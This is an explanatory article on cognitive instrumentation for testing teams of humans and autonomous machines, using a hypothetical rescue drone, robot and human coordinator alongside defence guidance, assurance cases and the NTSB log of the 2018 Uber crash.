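# Cognitive instrumentation in human-machine teams: measuring the machine, the human and the channel between them

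## What cognitive instrumentation is, and why mission results are not enough

Cognitive instrumentation means recording how a team of people and autonomous machines perceives, reasons and decides, alongside what the team achieves. It uses sensors, software logs and questions to the people involved. The term comes from testing military systems with autonomy, which here means the ability to choose their own actions within set limits, without a person directing each step. Engineers who test conventional equipment have long measured temperature, pressure, voltage and torque inside a machine. Cognitive instrumentation extends this practice to the software that interprets sensor data and picks actions, and to the people who work with it.

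The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that runs research centres for the US government, made the case for cognitive instrumentation in 2018. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) argued that testers would need new instruments to follow machines' internal decision processes. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) defined cognitive instrumentation as "any measurement of internal system states of the software modules" that make a system autonomous. For human-machine teams, it widened the definition to include the humans and the interface between human and machine. A year later, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) described an online course for the Defense Department's acquisition staff that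 included the method.

A measurement of this kind has to be interpreted. A table of numbers from inside a neural network, for example, does not by itself show that the network recognises cats by their ears and colouring. Haugh and colleagues point out that a complete description of a machine's internal state is usually too complex for anyone to understand, while a handful of readings is usually too little to explain anything. Testers therefore have to find the smallest set of measurements that supports the explanation they need, and that set varies with the purpose. A developer looking for a fault needs more detail than a commander who wants to know where the machine will stop being dependable.

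### A team, as opposed to a person with a tool

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, set three conditions for a team: people and machines must pursue the same goal, each affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. A tool, such as a camera drone steered by remote control, handles inputs but has no goals, needs a direct instruction before it acts, and completes only its assigned function. If a person searches one half of a disaster zone and a robot searches the other, and nothing passes between them, both serve the mission, but they are not a team because they do not coordinate.

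The distinction between a tool and a teammate changes what a tester has to measure. When a person uses a tool, measuring the two together captures performance well. In a team, the machine may give itself a task, control what the others hear, or create work for the human without anyone ordering it. Wojton and colleagues conclude that knowing a team's separate members is not enough to predict its performance.

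Their example is a rescue from a collapsed building. A drone locates survivors and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them from the rubble and brings them to a human medic. If a human coordinator replaces the medic, the example covers most of what a tester has to face. The drone chooses where to fly, marks possible survivors on a shared map and gives each mark a confidence level. The ground robot plans its own route and carries people out. The coordinator watches the map, decides who comes first when two survivors need the robot at once, and can redirect or stop either machine.

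Instruments can measure the machines, the human, and the channel between them. They record the internal state of the drone and the robot, meaning each machine's inputs, estimates, goals, plans and confidence at a given moment. They record the coordinator's attention, grasp of the situation, and workload, which is how much of a person's limited mental capacity the task is using. The channel is everything through which human and machine inform or direct each other. It includes the map, alerts, speech and commands, as well as behaviour that the coordinator watches, such as the robot halting at a doorway.

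### Why testing the results runs out

The IDA argument of 2018 starts with the size of a system's state space, the set of all combinations of relevant conditions. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no conditions affect the drone's search, such as whether there is smoke, whether it is dark and whether the thermal camera works. They combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. At one test a minute, day and night, a test team would need two years to try each combination once, and ten more conditions would multiply the work by 1,024. Real conditions are rarely yes-or-no, and Sparrow and colleagues also include the contents of the machine's memory, the mission and the available courses of action. The number grows even faster when a human shares the perceiving, reasoning and choosing.

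A system with a huge state space can still be tested if engineers know which conditions matter and how. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of car tyres. Nobody can test a tyre on every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and curve, but engineers know from physics which of these matter and how performance varies with them. They can therefore test a few combinations, selected using a branch of statistics called design of experiments, and infer the rest. Autonomous software has no comparable theory. Testers do not know beforehand which inputs will matter, and a small change in an input can produce a large change in behaviour somewhere between two points they tested.

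Random sampling looks like a way round this, and it needs some arithmetic. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. After n successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would have given such a clean run only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 100. Showing a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 47,000 if there is one failure. Sparrow and colleagues note that for systems containing explosive materials, analysts typically have to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million before the systems enter service, and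 that testing cannot feasibly confirm such rates. By the same formula, confirming them would take about 3 million or 30 million trials without a failure.

The bound also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as the missions will. Suppose the drone misses half of all survivors in heavy smoke and none in clear air, and 1% of the test runs have heavy smoke. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.5%, and a hundred test runs have a 61% chance of showing no failure at all. If the same drone is sent to a fire where 40% of the searches take place in smoke, it fails 20% of the time. The test statistics were correct, but only for conditions with little smoke. Sparrow and colleagues consider the relevant distribution unknown for autonomous systems "even in the absence of an adversary", and an adversary would seek out the conditions in which the drone fails. It is also doubtful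 that the trials are independent, because machines that share a design and training are likely to share their failures. Ten identical drones searching the same rubble therefore do not amount to ten independent trials.

### One bad result, several causes

Suppose that in a test the robot never reaches a survivor lying under a slab. Sparrow and colleagues divide what happens inside a machine into perception, which turns sensor data into entries in a world model (the machine's stored description of its surroundings and of itself); reasoning, which draws conclusions from those entries; and selection, which chooses an action. They list the possible faults behind a missed warning from a radar, and the same faults could occur with the drone. Its sensor may not have picked up the survivor. Perception may have classed a warm body as debris. Reasoning may have produced the false conclusion that the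 robot had already collected this person. Selection may have chosen a poor way to raise the alert, such as a small icon at the edge of the map. Or the alert may have been clear and the coordinator overlooked it.

The mission record has the entry "survivor not recovered" in every case, but the repairs are very different. One calls for a better camera, another for different training data, and another for a new display or a coordinator with less to do. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what was in the drone's world model, what it sent, and what the coordinator noticed. The same problem arose after a real accident, in which an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. While investigators were still examining the death, Sparrow and colleagues proposed explanations involving perception, reasoning, or a design that left braking to the human driver. They offered all of them as speculation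 because they could not choose among them without the car's internal record.

Diagnosis also has to establish whether a shortfall can be fixed. With radar, a missed fast-moving target points to a defect that engineers can fix. For slow targets, fewer misses mean more false alarms, and someone has to decide which error the mission can better tolerate. Some stationary targets are indistinguishable from their background, whatever the design. The drone's misses could divide in the same way into survivors in the open, survivors half hidden by dust, and survivors under a metre of concrete. A developer who sees only a single miss rate can't tell these groups apart, and may spend a year trying to reduce misses that no design can prevent.

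A team may fail without either member being at fault. The robot might set off by the north stairwell while the coordinator clears the south one for it. Either plan would have worked if both had followed it. Sparrow and colleagues write that testers may be unable to attribute this kind of failure to the machine or the human. It becomes visible only if somebody has recorded both plans and what the robot and the coordinator communicated to each other.

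Looking inside a system is useful for finding faults, but also for interpreting tests that went well. In his 2019 briefing, Tate argues that testers should care about right behaviour for the right reasons, because the reasons carry over to situations that nobody will test. Haugh and colleagues repeat, without a reference, the story of an image analysis system that learned to tell American from Russian military equipment by whether the picture was brightly lit. Such a system would pass any number of tests built from the same collection of photographs, but a record of what it responded to would reveal the problem after a few tests.

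This argument rests on the structure of the problem. The 2018 papers do not compare an instrumented development programme with an uninstrumented one, so they do not measure how much faster or more accurate diagnosis becomes. They also acknowledge that perception, reasoning and selection do not always separate cleanly, in people or in some kinds of AI. The argument does establish that outcomes alone cannot answer certain questions on which repair and safe use depend.

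### The Defense Department's guidance

Seven years later, the method is officially recognized, but very little equipment exists for it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers cognitive instrumentation in section 5.5.1 (printed pages 157 to 160) and calls it "an emerging solution". Testers monitor data on an autonomous system's perception, reasoning and planning to gain insight into its internal state and decision-making, so that they can see why it behaves as it does.

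It recommends four things. Developers should build instruments into the system to capture data in real time, during both testing and operation. The data should cover sensor readings, the machine's internal picture of its environment and how it reached its decisions. Testers need ways to display all this, including where the system was uncertain. They should also run experiments, deliberately varying the test conditions and watching how the internal processes respond. For example, the drone's confidence that it has found a survivor might stay the same as testers add smoke, which would not show up in an unchanged success rate.

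The Department of Defense acknowledges that instrumentation makes testing more complicated, requires specialised staff who may be overwhelmed by the volume of data, and depends on an internal framework that is expensive to build. It also warns that recordings from AI components may not make the system understandable. Testers may need separate techniques from explainable AI, the field that tries to put a model's outputs into terms people can follow. The department says that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking and, in place of tools, refers the reader to a survey of explainable AI. Its section lists benefits ranging from early fault detection to ethics and regulation but gives no worked case, so it is best read as a statement of what the department wants the method to do.

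Earlier IDA work raises two obstacles that Section 5.5.1 does not discuss. Tate and Sparrow warn that a vendor may see a request to instrument its software as an attempt to get intellectual property the government never paid for. Sparrow and colleagues add that limits on space, weight and power will sometimes restrict what a system can carry, which matters a good deal on a small drone. Section 5.5.1 is also almost entirely about the machine, and the guidebook covers human-machine team performance under a separate heading. A test team that followed only this section would have a detailed log of the drone but no data on the coordinator who ignored it.

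### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Four terms describe the human side of that failure, and writers on autonomy often conflate them. Trust is a person's attitude that the machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does: accepting the machine's output, checking it, overriding it or ignoring it. Trust and reliance can differ, as when a coordinator who distrusts the drone still follows its alerts because there is no time to check them. Trustworthiness is how far the machine, or the team, deserves trust, whatever anyone feels about it. Calibration is how closely trust matches actual reliability and, for a machine, how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

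The literature does not use these terms consistently. Sparrow and colleagues define reliance as a willingness to depend on the machine, which is closer to an attitude than an action. They also use "mistrust" for trusting a machine too much, where most readers would expect the opposite. They describe calibration by plotting the reliability a person perceives against the machine's actual reliability, with good calibration along the diagonal. People above the diagonal fail to check the machine when they should, and people below it underuse what the machine can do. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introductory paper for testers, stresses that trust is relational and depends on context, so different stakeholders call for different tests.

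The definition of trustworthiness that matters most for teams comes from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. A system is trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably (1) does its job well and (2) avoids doing undesirable things, and that (3) the humans it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly. A machine can meet the first two requirements on a test bench and fail the third in use. Tate's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom. He also cites AI systems for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. Researchers have attributed this to people behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment, which is also a problem for tests of human-machine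 teams.

A team can do worse with a better machine. In a hypothetical search for 100 survivors, one drone finds 95, but its earlier false alarms have made the coordinator wary. She sets aside one correct alert in five, so the team reaches 76 people. A cheaper drone finds only 85, but she understands its weaknesses and sets aside one correct alert in twenty, so that team reaches about 81. A tester who compared only the drones would buy the first, which is the wrong choice. Comparing the team totals would lead the tester to the right drone, but would not reveal that a change to the alerts, or a week of training, might have brought the first team close to 95.

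Whoever authorises the team's use needs assurance, which is different from the coordinator's trust. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in stated contexts. That confidence usually rests on an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use. Records of internal state can supply some of that evidence when the required failure rate is too low to verify by counting failures.

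### Would enough outcome data make this unnecessary?

A sceptic may argue that a rescue team exists to get people out, so testers should count the people rescued and leave the drone's reasoning to its makers. That is sound advice for some systems. Sparrow and colleagues exempt machines that act on simple thresholds, such as anti-lock brakes, for which traditional testing works well. Tate and Sparrow state that a sample of tests can represent the whole state space when testers know which parameters matter, there are not too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and testers know in advance where it might change abruptly. A large number of trials can also be enough if conditions stay the same. A warehouse robot that makes a thousand identical lifts a day in an unchanging building completes 30,000 trials in a month, and if a dropped box costs little, its owner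 has no pressing need to know why the robot dropped it.

The rescue team's situation is very different from that warehouse's, since no two collapsed buildings are the same. At ten full exercises a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years, and the developers would revise the software in that time. Strictly, the count restarts after each revision that could affect the result. The coordinator also changes as she learns, gets tired, and adjusts how much she relies on the machine after every false alarm, so by the thousandth exercise it is no longer the same team.

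Simulation does not solve the sceptic's problem. A computer might run 30,000 searches overnight, but the resulting bound would hold only for the simulated mixture of smoke, rubble and light, and the real mixture is still unknown. The simulation would also leave out the coordinator or replace her with a model that needs evidence of its own. Simulated runs are more useful for finding problems than for showing that there are none. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, places a system's software in a virtual environment and searches for conditions where it performs badly or where small changes in input have large effects. Haugh and colleagues suggest adding cognitive instrumentation to the tool, because the search finds where performance drops but does not explain why.

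The sceptic is right that internal records have no value apart from outcomes. Sparrow and colleagues observe that whether a world model is adequate depends on the mission, and that contents the machine never uses have no operational value. A drone that gets the colour of every wall wrong has a faulty world model, but the fault does not affect the mission if colour plays no part in finding survivors. Testers need mission results to find out whether such an error matters.

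## Deciding what to measure

In an hour, the drone, the robot and the coordinator can produce more data than anyone will read, so testers have to decide beforehand what they need. Tate's 2019 briefing starts from the decision that the data must support, which is whether to approve the team for use, and from the assurance case behind it. The case makes a claim, which needs an argument. The argument needs evidence, which comes from measurements made with instruments. Testers who plan in this order know why they are installing each sensor. If they start from the sensors they already own, they may end up with a pile of evidence that doesn't form an argument, which Tate warns against.

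The 2025 Department of Defense guidebook describes a common layout for such a case. The people writing the case state a top-level claim, for example that the team is safe to use in collapsed buildings, and split it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with concrete evidence. They give arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. They also list and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

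Developers have to start building the case early. Tate cites a 2004 standard for software reliability under which they build it as they make design decisions, instead of using it to justify a finished product. If a robot's designers learn only at the end that they needed a record of its rejected plans, the robot may have no way of supplying one. According to the guidebook, good cases take a lot of time, and it is hard to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves. Tate adds that a machine working with people in real time needs a more sophisticated case than a fully autonomous one. He doesn't prove this, but the following example makes it plausible because most of its steps involve a person.

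### One claim, worked through

Suppose the case for the rescue team includes the claim that the coordinator will notice and stop a wrong rescue decision in time. The claim matters because an authority might accept a robot that sometimes makes bad choices if a person reliably catches them. Testers can't measure it until they define "wrong" and "in time".

To judge whether a decision was wrong, testers need a test oracle, a way of establishing what the correct decision would have been. In an exercise, they can place dummies in the rubble, assign each one an injury, and set a rule for who comes first. This gives them ground truth, independently known facts they can check measurements against. If the robot heads for a dummy with a broken wrist while one with severe bleeding is within reach, the decision is wrong, regardless of how the robot's software and the coordinator assessed the injuries.

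"In time" means before the last moment at which stopping still helps. If the robot is about to cross a weak floor, that moment comes just before it reaches the edge. Let D be the time from the robot's decision to that moment. The claim holds in a particular case if

t(display) + t(look) + t(judge) + t(command) + t(halt) ≤ D,

where the terms are the times for the plan to appear on the map, for the coordinator to look at it, for her to judge that it is wrong, for her to give the command, and for the robot to receive it and halt. With illustrative figures of 5, 40, 20, 3 and 7 seconds, the total is 75 seconds, which leaves 15 to spare if D is 90. If another alert keeps her from looking for 60 seconds instead of 40, the total is 95 and the robot is already on the floor. An average of 75 seconds would therefore prove little. Testers need the share of cases that meet the deadline, and they need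 it for busy periods as well as quiet ones.

The same chain shows how reliable steps can combine into a mediocre safeguard. Suppose, again for illustration, that the plan appears on the map in good time in 98% of cases, she looks at it early enough in 90% of those, she recognises the error in 90% of the cases where she looks early enough, and the robot halts before the deadline in 95% of the cases where she recognises it. The whole chain then works in 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 75%, of cases. About one wrong decision in four gets through, even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

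To show with 95% confidence that a coordinator stops at least 90% of the robot's wrong decisions, testers must see her stop 29 in a row in time, by the formula for trials without a failure. If the robot decides wrongly once in 50 times, they would have to watch about 1,450 decisions to collect that many. In practice they will have to plant errors, which creates a reason to doubt the result, because a coordinator who meets a wrong decision every ten minutes is likely to watch more closely than one who meets one a month. Testers can space out the planted errors, keep her from knowing when they will come, and compare her performance early and late in a long shift. They also need to test several coordinators, because 29 successes by one alert person are little evidence of how her colleagues would perform.

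Another defeater is that she may have no way to see the error. If the drone has classed a trapped person as debris, the map shows no survivor, and the robot's decision to go elsewhere looks sensible. She can't catch this error by paying attention, because her only view of the building comes from the drone that made the error. Testers should therefore record, for every wrong decision, whether anything on her display or in her surroundings could have revealed it. A low rate of stops may call for training if the information was there. Otherwise, the team needs another source, such as a second camera or a call from a firefighter on the ground.

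Testers also need a second claim, that the coordinator lets correct decisions stand, because she could satisfy the first by stopping every decision, and then nobody would be rescued. Suppose the robot makes 200 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and she stops 18 of the wrong ones and 36 of the right ones. She has caught 90% of the errors, but two-thirds of her 54 stops were needless, and each of those may have delayed a rescue by some minutes. Wojton and colleagues cite earlier research in which some intervention improved performance but too much harmed it. Testers therefore have to collect the same signals for the decisions she should have left alone.

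The last task is to choose instruments that can supply the evidence, which is harder for some steps than for others. To time the robot's halt, testers need to know when the command left her console, when it reached the robot and when the wheels stopped. Software logs supply these times, provided the clocks agree, and testers can check the logs against footage from an outside camera. It is much harder to measure when she recognizes that the robot is going to the wrong person, because no sensor detects that thought. Testers need a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for a state they cannot observe directly. They might ask her where the robot is heading and whom it is going to collect, then compare her answers with its plan. The table lists the signals for each step. Alongside these signals, testers need the test staff's own record of the dummies and their injuries.

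| Step in the argument | Signals from the machines | Signals from the coordinator | Signals from the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot makes a wrong decision | Chosen survivor and route, rejected options, injury estimates and confidence at that moment | Her own view of who should come first | Information about survivors that had passed in either direction |
| The plan reaches her | Time at which the robot committed itself | Whether she was at the display | Time and form in which the plan appeared; lost or late messages |
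| She looks at it | Other alerts the machines sent at the same time | Direction of gaze; other tasks in hand | Position, size and duration of the plan on the map |
| She recognises the error | Reasons for the choice that the robot held in memory | Her account of where the robot is going and why | Whether the display held the facts that reveal the error |
| She commands a stop | Whether the stop function was available | Time of her decision; her belief about her authority to intervene | Time and content of the command, including failed attempts |
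| The robot halts before the deadline | Times of receipt and halt; position at the halt | Whether she checks that it has stopped | Transmission time; confirmation on her screen |

### Checking the list against two frameworks

Working backwards from a claim identifies only the measures that claim requires, so it won't reveal other claims that the writers of an assurance case may have overlooked. A general list of measures helps to find them. Wojton and colleagues offer one in their 2021 framework, which sorts measures into capability, interaction and performance, and applies each category to the team, the human and the machine.

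Capability covers the abilities that the team brings to a test. These include the coordinator's training, knowledge of the mission and experience with the machines, and the robot's sensors, software and stored mission knowledge. Interaction covers how the members work during the mission, so it includes things that change during the test, such as the coordinator's attention or the robot's use of its processing power. Performance covers decisions and results. For the claim about wrong decisions, a working stop button and a coordinator who knows how to use it are capabilities. Her attention to the map and the messages between her and the robot are part of interaction, and the robot's halt before the weak floor is part of performance. A test report that mentioned only the button would show that the team could stop a bad decision, but not that it would do so.

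The framework applies the same standard to people and machines, so testers who assess a person's attention and judgement should also assess how the machine processes information and makes choices. It also includes 25 measures for the team as a whole, which make sense only when two or more members are active. One of these is the joint world model, meaning how far the members' pictures of the situation are compatible. The pictures can be compatible without being the same. For example, the robot may store a building as a grid of passable squares while the coordinator thinks of rooms and stairs, and this works as long as "the north stairwell" corresponds to particular squares. Another measure is workload transfer, the passing of tasks between members. A robot that refers every doubtful choice to the coordinator will make few mistakes of its own, but testers who measure only the robot will miss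 the extra work this gives her.

Wojton and colleagues say that measures should be relevant to the mission, quantitative and, if possible, objective. Some measures on their own list are hard to fit to these criteria. They note that testers often measure workload with subjective scales, and they define cohesion partly by the satisfaction of members' needs, which has no obvious meaning for a ground robot. The framework is meant to show whether a team is effective in general, beyond the task that testers observed, but the briefing supports this with a worked illustration and no trial data. The framework also sets no thresholds and does not rank the measures, so it is safer to use as a checklist than as a test plan.

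Section 5.4.3 of the Department of Defense guidebook covers the performance of teams of humans and autonomous systems. It groups its methods around role clarity and the allocation of control, situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next), and collaboration and communication. The 2021 framework has counterparts to all of these, and both documents include what passes between team members as a separate thing to measure.

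The guidebook is more useful on how the test should vary with the human's role. When a person must approve each action, testers should check whether the interface supports an informed decision. When a person supervises and can intervene, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. When no person takes part during the action, testers should check that the machine acts reliably within the human's instructions. The coordinator mostly supervises, so testers following the guidebook would measure the robot's alerts and her responses together. The guidebook also calls for tests under stress, high workload and fatigue, and for clear rules on who hands control to whom.

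Section 5.4.3 is weaker on definitions. It tells testers to use standardised metrics for situation awareness and role clarity but specifies none, and refers them to other publications on awareness, communication of intent and trust. The guidebook also acknowledges that the department's models and measures for such teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Wojton and colleagues define each of their terms, so a test team can take definitions from the 2021 framework and use the guidebook to choose test conditions. The team can look for missing claims with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the guidebook covers in the section before 5.4.3. Analysts map who controls what and search for unsafe control actions and their causes, including moments when it is unclear who is in charge.

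Neither document specifies how to keep measuring the team once it enters service. The 2021 framework leaves longer periods and repeated missions for future work, while the guidebook calls for continuous assessment but gives no schedule or reduced set of measures for daily use. In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue that testing should involve human users throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors methods need adapting for deployed systems that require continuing evaluation. This affects the rescue team's choice of instruments from the start, because an observer who can attend twenty exercises can't attend every call-out for five years.

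### Choosing between measures

Most cells in the table allow more than one measure. Testers can compare them by asking whether each measure tracks the thing named in the claim (validity), whether it responds to changes large enough to matter (sensitivity), and whether it helps them distinguish one cause from another. They should also ask how soon the result arrives, how much the measurement disturbs the task, and how much money, staff and exercise time it requires.

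What to measure depends on the claim being tested and how the result will be used. A log of the coordinator's stop commands is a valid measure of when she stops the robot, but a poor measure of whether she notices a bad decision, because she may notice one and do nothing. A result that arrives a day late can still guide a redesign, but can't warn anyone during a mission. Measurement can disturb machines as well as people. If detailed logging slows the robot's planning by two seconds, researchers are testing a slower robot than the one that will enter service.

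The criteria can conflict. For example, one way to study whether she notices errors is to log stop commands. Another is to pause the exercise, blank the screen and ask her where the robot is going and why.

| Criterion | Log of stop commands | Question during a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Good for stopping, poor for noticing | Good for what she understands at that moment |
| Sensitivity | Detects delays of a fraction of a second, but only if she gives a command | A few answers per exercise; can miss brief lapses |
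| Telling causes apart | Poor: a missing command has many explanations | Good: separates not knowing the plan from misjudging it |
| Delay | Almost none | Minutes, or longer if staff must score the answers |
| Disturbance of the task | Almost none | High: it interrupts her and hints at what to watch |
| Cost | Low once the software records commands | Exercise time, and staff to write and score questions |

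The log is better than questions on delay, disturbance, cost and timing, but those advantages don't help if it doesn't measure what testers need to know. Suppose the log shows that the operator failed to stop 12 of 40 planted errors. Questions at comparable moments in separate runs might show that she usually knew where the robot was heading but thought the survivor there was the more urgent case. Displaying the injury estimates might then help, but a larger route marker would not. Testers would do best to run the log in every exercise and ask questions only in separate runs, because pausing to ask them just after a planted error would spoil the timing the log measures.

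Before buying an instrument, it also helps to write down which results would change the argument. If no reading of the coordinator's heart rate would lead anyone to change the display, the training or the decision to approve the team, the test doesn't need to measure heart rate.

### What official rules demand

Rules settle some of these choices in advance. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, governs American weapons with autonomy. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the rescue team. It is still relevant because it defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which closely resembles the coordinator's claim.

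Section 3 of the directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic testing during development and under operational conditions, including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Testers must confirm that the AI is robust and that developers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. After the initial operational tests, the department's director of operational testing can direct programmes to collect system data, and developers must test later changes to make sure that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require new tests.

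The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that show the system's status, and that have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before fielding weapons that need approval from senior officials, reviewers must verify that the interface, training and doctrine have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive doesn't name a measure of that judgement or set a minimum rate at which operators must catch errors. In the terms of the 2021 framework, the directive is explicit about capability but leaves testers to work out how to measure interaction.

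The directive's 2023 wording may change soon. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, so a test team should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

Civilian teams in Europe come under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act may class a fire service's rescue robot as high-risk if the robot sets priorities for emergency responders. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor operation. Article 14 requires a design that lets people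 oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and being able to override or stop it. These duties start on different dates for different classes of system. Article 12 does not require a record of what the overseer saw or understood, so a fire service will need evidence beyond the machine's log to show that its coordinator can oversee the robot as Article 14 describes.

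## Recording what the machine perceived, inferred and chose

To explain a machine's decision, testers have to follow the data through its software. This is easiest when the software has separate stages, because testers can record what each stage passes to the next. In the drone, a detector turns thermal images into a list of warm objects, a tracker enters them in the world model, a predictor estimates what will happen next, and a planner decides where to fly and whom to alert. A machine that runs one neural network from camera to motors has no such stages, so testers have to examine the activity inside the network.

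*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA paper, argues that diagnosis requires at least a record of the inputs a machine received and the behaviour it produced, and recommends recording the steps in between as well. It also argues that the machine must do the recording, because human notes are too coarse. Suppose a tester writes "light smoke, survivor half covered" for two runs, and the drone finds the survivor in only one of them. Judging by the notes, the drone's behaviour looks random. But its software received different pixels in each run, and might always give the same answer for the same pixels.

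### What to log

The table lists eight kinds of record for the drone, with the faults that each can expose.

| Record | What it contains | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Thermal and colour images, position, sensor settings | A blocked or broken sensor; a survivor who was never in view |
| Detected objects | Location and class of every object, including rejected candidates | A missed survivor; a person classed as debris |
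| World model | The map, each survivor's status, the robot's position, the age of each entry | Wrong, outdated or duplicate entries; facts that the model has no place for |
| Predicted outcomes | Expected flight times, battery use and arrival of the robot | A false conclusion from correct entries |
| Options considered | Possible routes and alerts, with the score of each | A good option that the planner never generated or scored wrongly |
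| Option chosen | The action, the time of commitment and the deciding score or rule | A choice that conflicts with the mission's priorities; a command that the motors did not carry out |
| Confidence | The figure attached to each detection and prediction at the time | Overconfidence; a threshold that suppressed a correct detection |
| Software version | Code, trained model, settings, and anything learned since installation | A fault that arrived with an update; differences between supposedly identical drones |

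Each record needs a timestamp and an identifier that links it to the data it came from. Otherwise a tester may know that the drone detected a warm object at 14:03:20 and sent an alert at 14:03:26, but not whether the alert concerned that object. The log must also keep old values when the software changes them. If the drone classes a woman as debris and corrects itself a minute later, a tester who sees only the latest value could conclude that the planner had the right information from the start.

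Recording rejected candidates matters because detectors usually discard anything below a set confidence. If the drone detected a trapped man with a confidence of 0.48 and the threshold was 0.50, a log of only accepted detections would look the same as if the camera had picked up nothing. Lowering the threshold might help in the first case but would not help if the camera had picked up nothing.

### The log of a fatal crash

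The 2018 Uber crash shows what investigators can settle with a decision log. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later obtained the internal record that Sparrow and colleagues had lacked and published a timeline. The next table condenses it.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
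| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately static and moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Static, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and a plan to slow gradually |

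The sensors detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The perception software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the history of her movements, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Once it recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concern about false alarms. It then did not brake hard because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. The log is therefore evidence of failures in perception, prediction and choice together, which Sparrow and colleagues had offered as separate explanations. The log also recorded the software version, which mattered because the rest of Uber's fleet of the same model used the same system.

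The times show when a different decision could still have helped. The recorded speeds imply that the car was nearly 50 metres from the point of impact when it first classed her as a bicycle, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. When it detected the emergency, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 40.

The machine's log does not show the whole cause. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. That finding depended on a camera pointed at the operator.

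### Telling one fault from another

Sparrow and colleagues describe four pairs of easily confused faults and the evidence that would distinguish them. Much of that evidence can come from replay, in which testers feed the recorded inputs into the same software version, replace one stage's output with the correct value, and see whether the decision changes.

To tell flawed perception from poor reasoning, testers compare the drone's world model with the ground truth at the moment of the decision. They need a readable record of what the model contained and a specification of what it should have contained, given what reached the sensors. They must also check the timing, because a correct entry is useless if it arrives after the planner has acted. Suppose the drone flies past a dummy without sending an alert. Testers put the dummy's true position and condition into the world model and replay the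 event. If the drone now sends an alert, the fault lies in perception or the sensor. If it still sends none, something later in the chain is also wrong. To separate perception from the sensor, testers can examine the raw image. If nobody can find the dummy in it, a better detector is unlikely to help.

**Poor reasoning or a bad choice.** Sparrow and colleagues define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the machine's understanding of the world is complete and correct. Suppose the robot goes to a survivor with a broken wrist instead of one with severe bleeding. The world model has both injuries right, but the log gives an estimate of 20 minutes for the journey to the bleeding survivor, which really takes five. Testers correct the estimate and run the planner again. If it now picks the bleeding survivor, the mistake was in the reasoning. If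 it still picks the survivor with the broken wrist, they should look at how the planner weighs injuries against distance.

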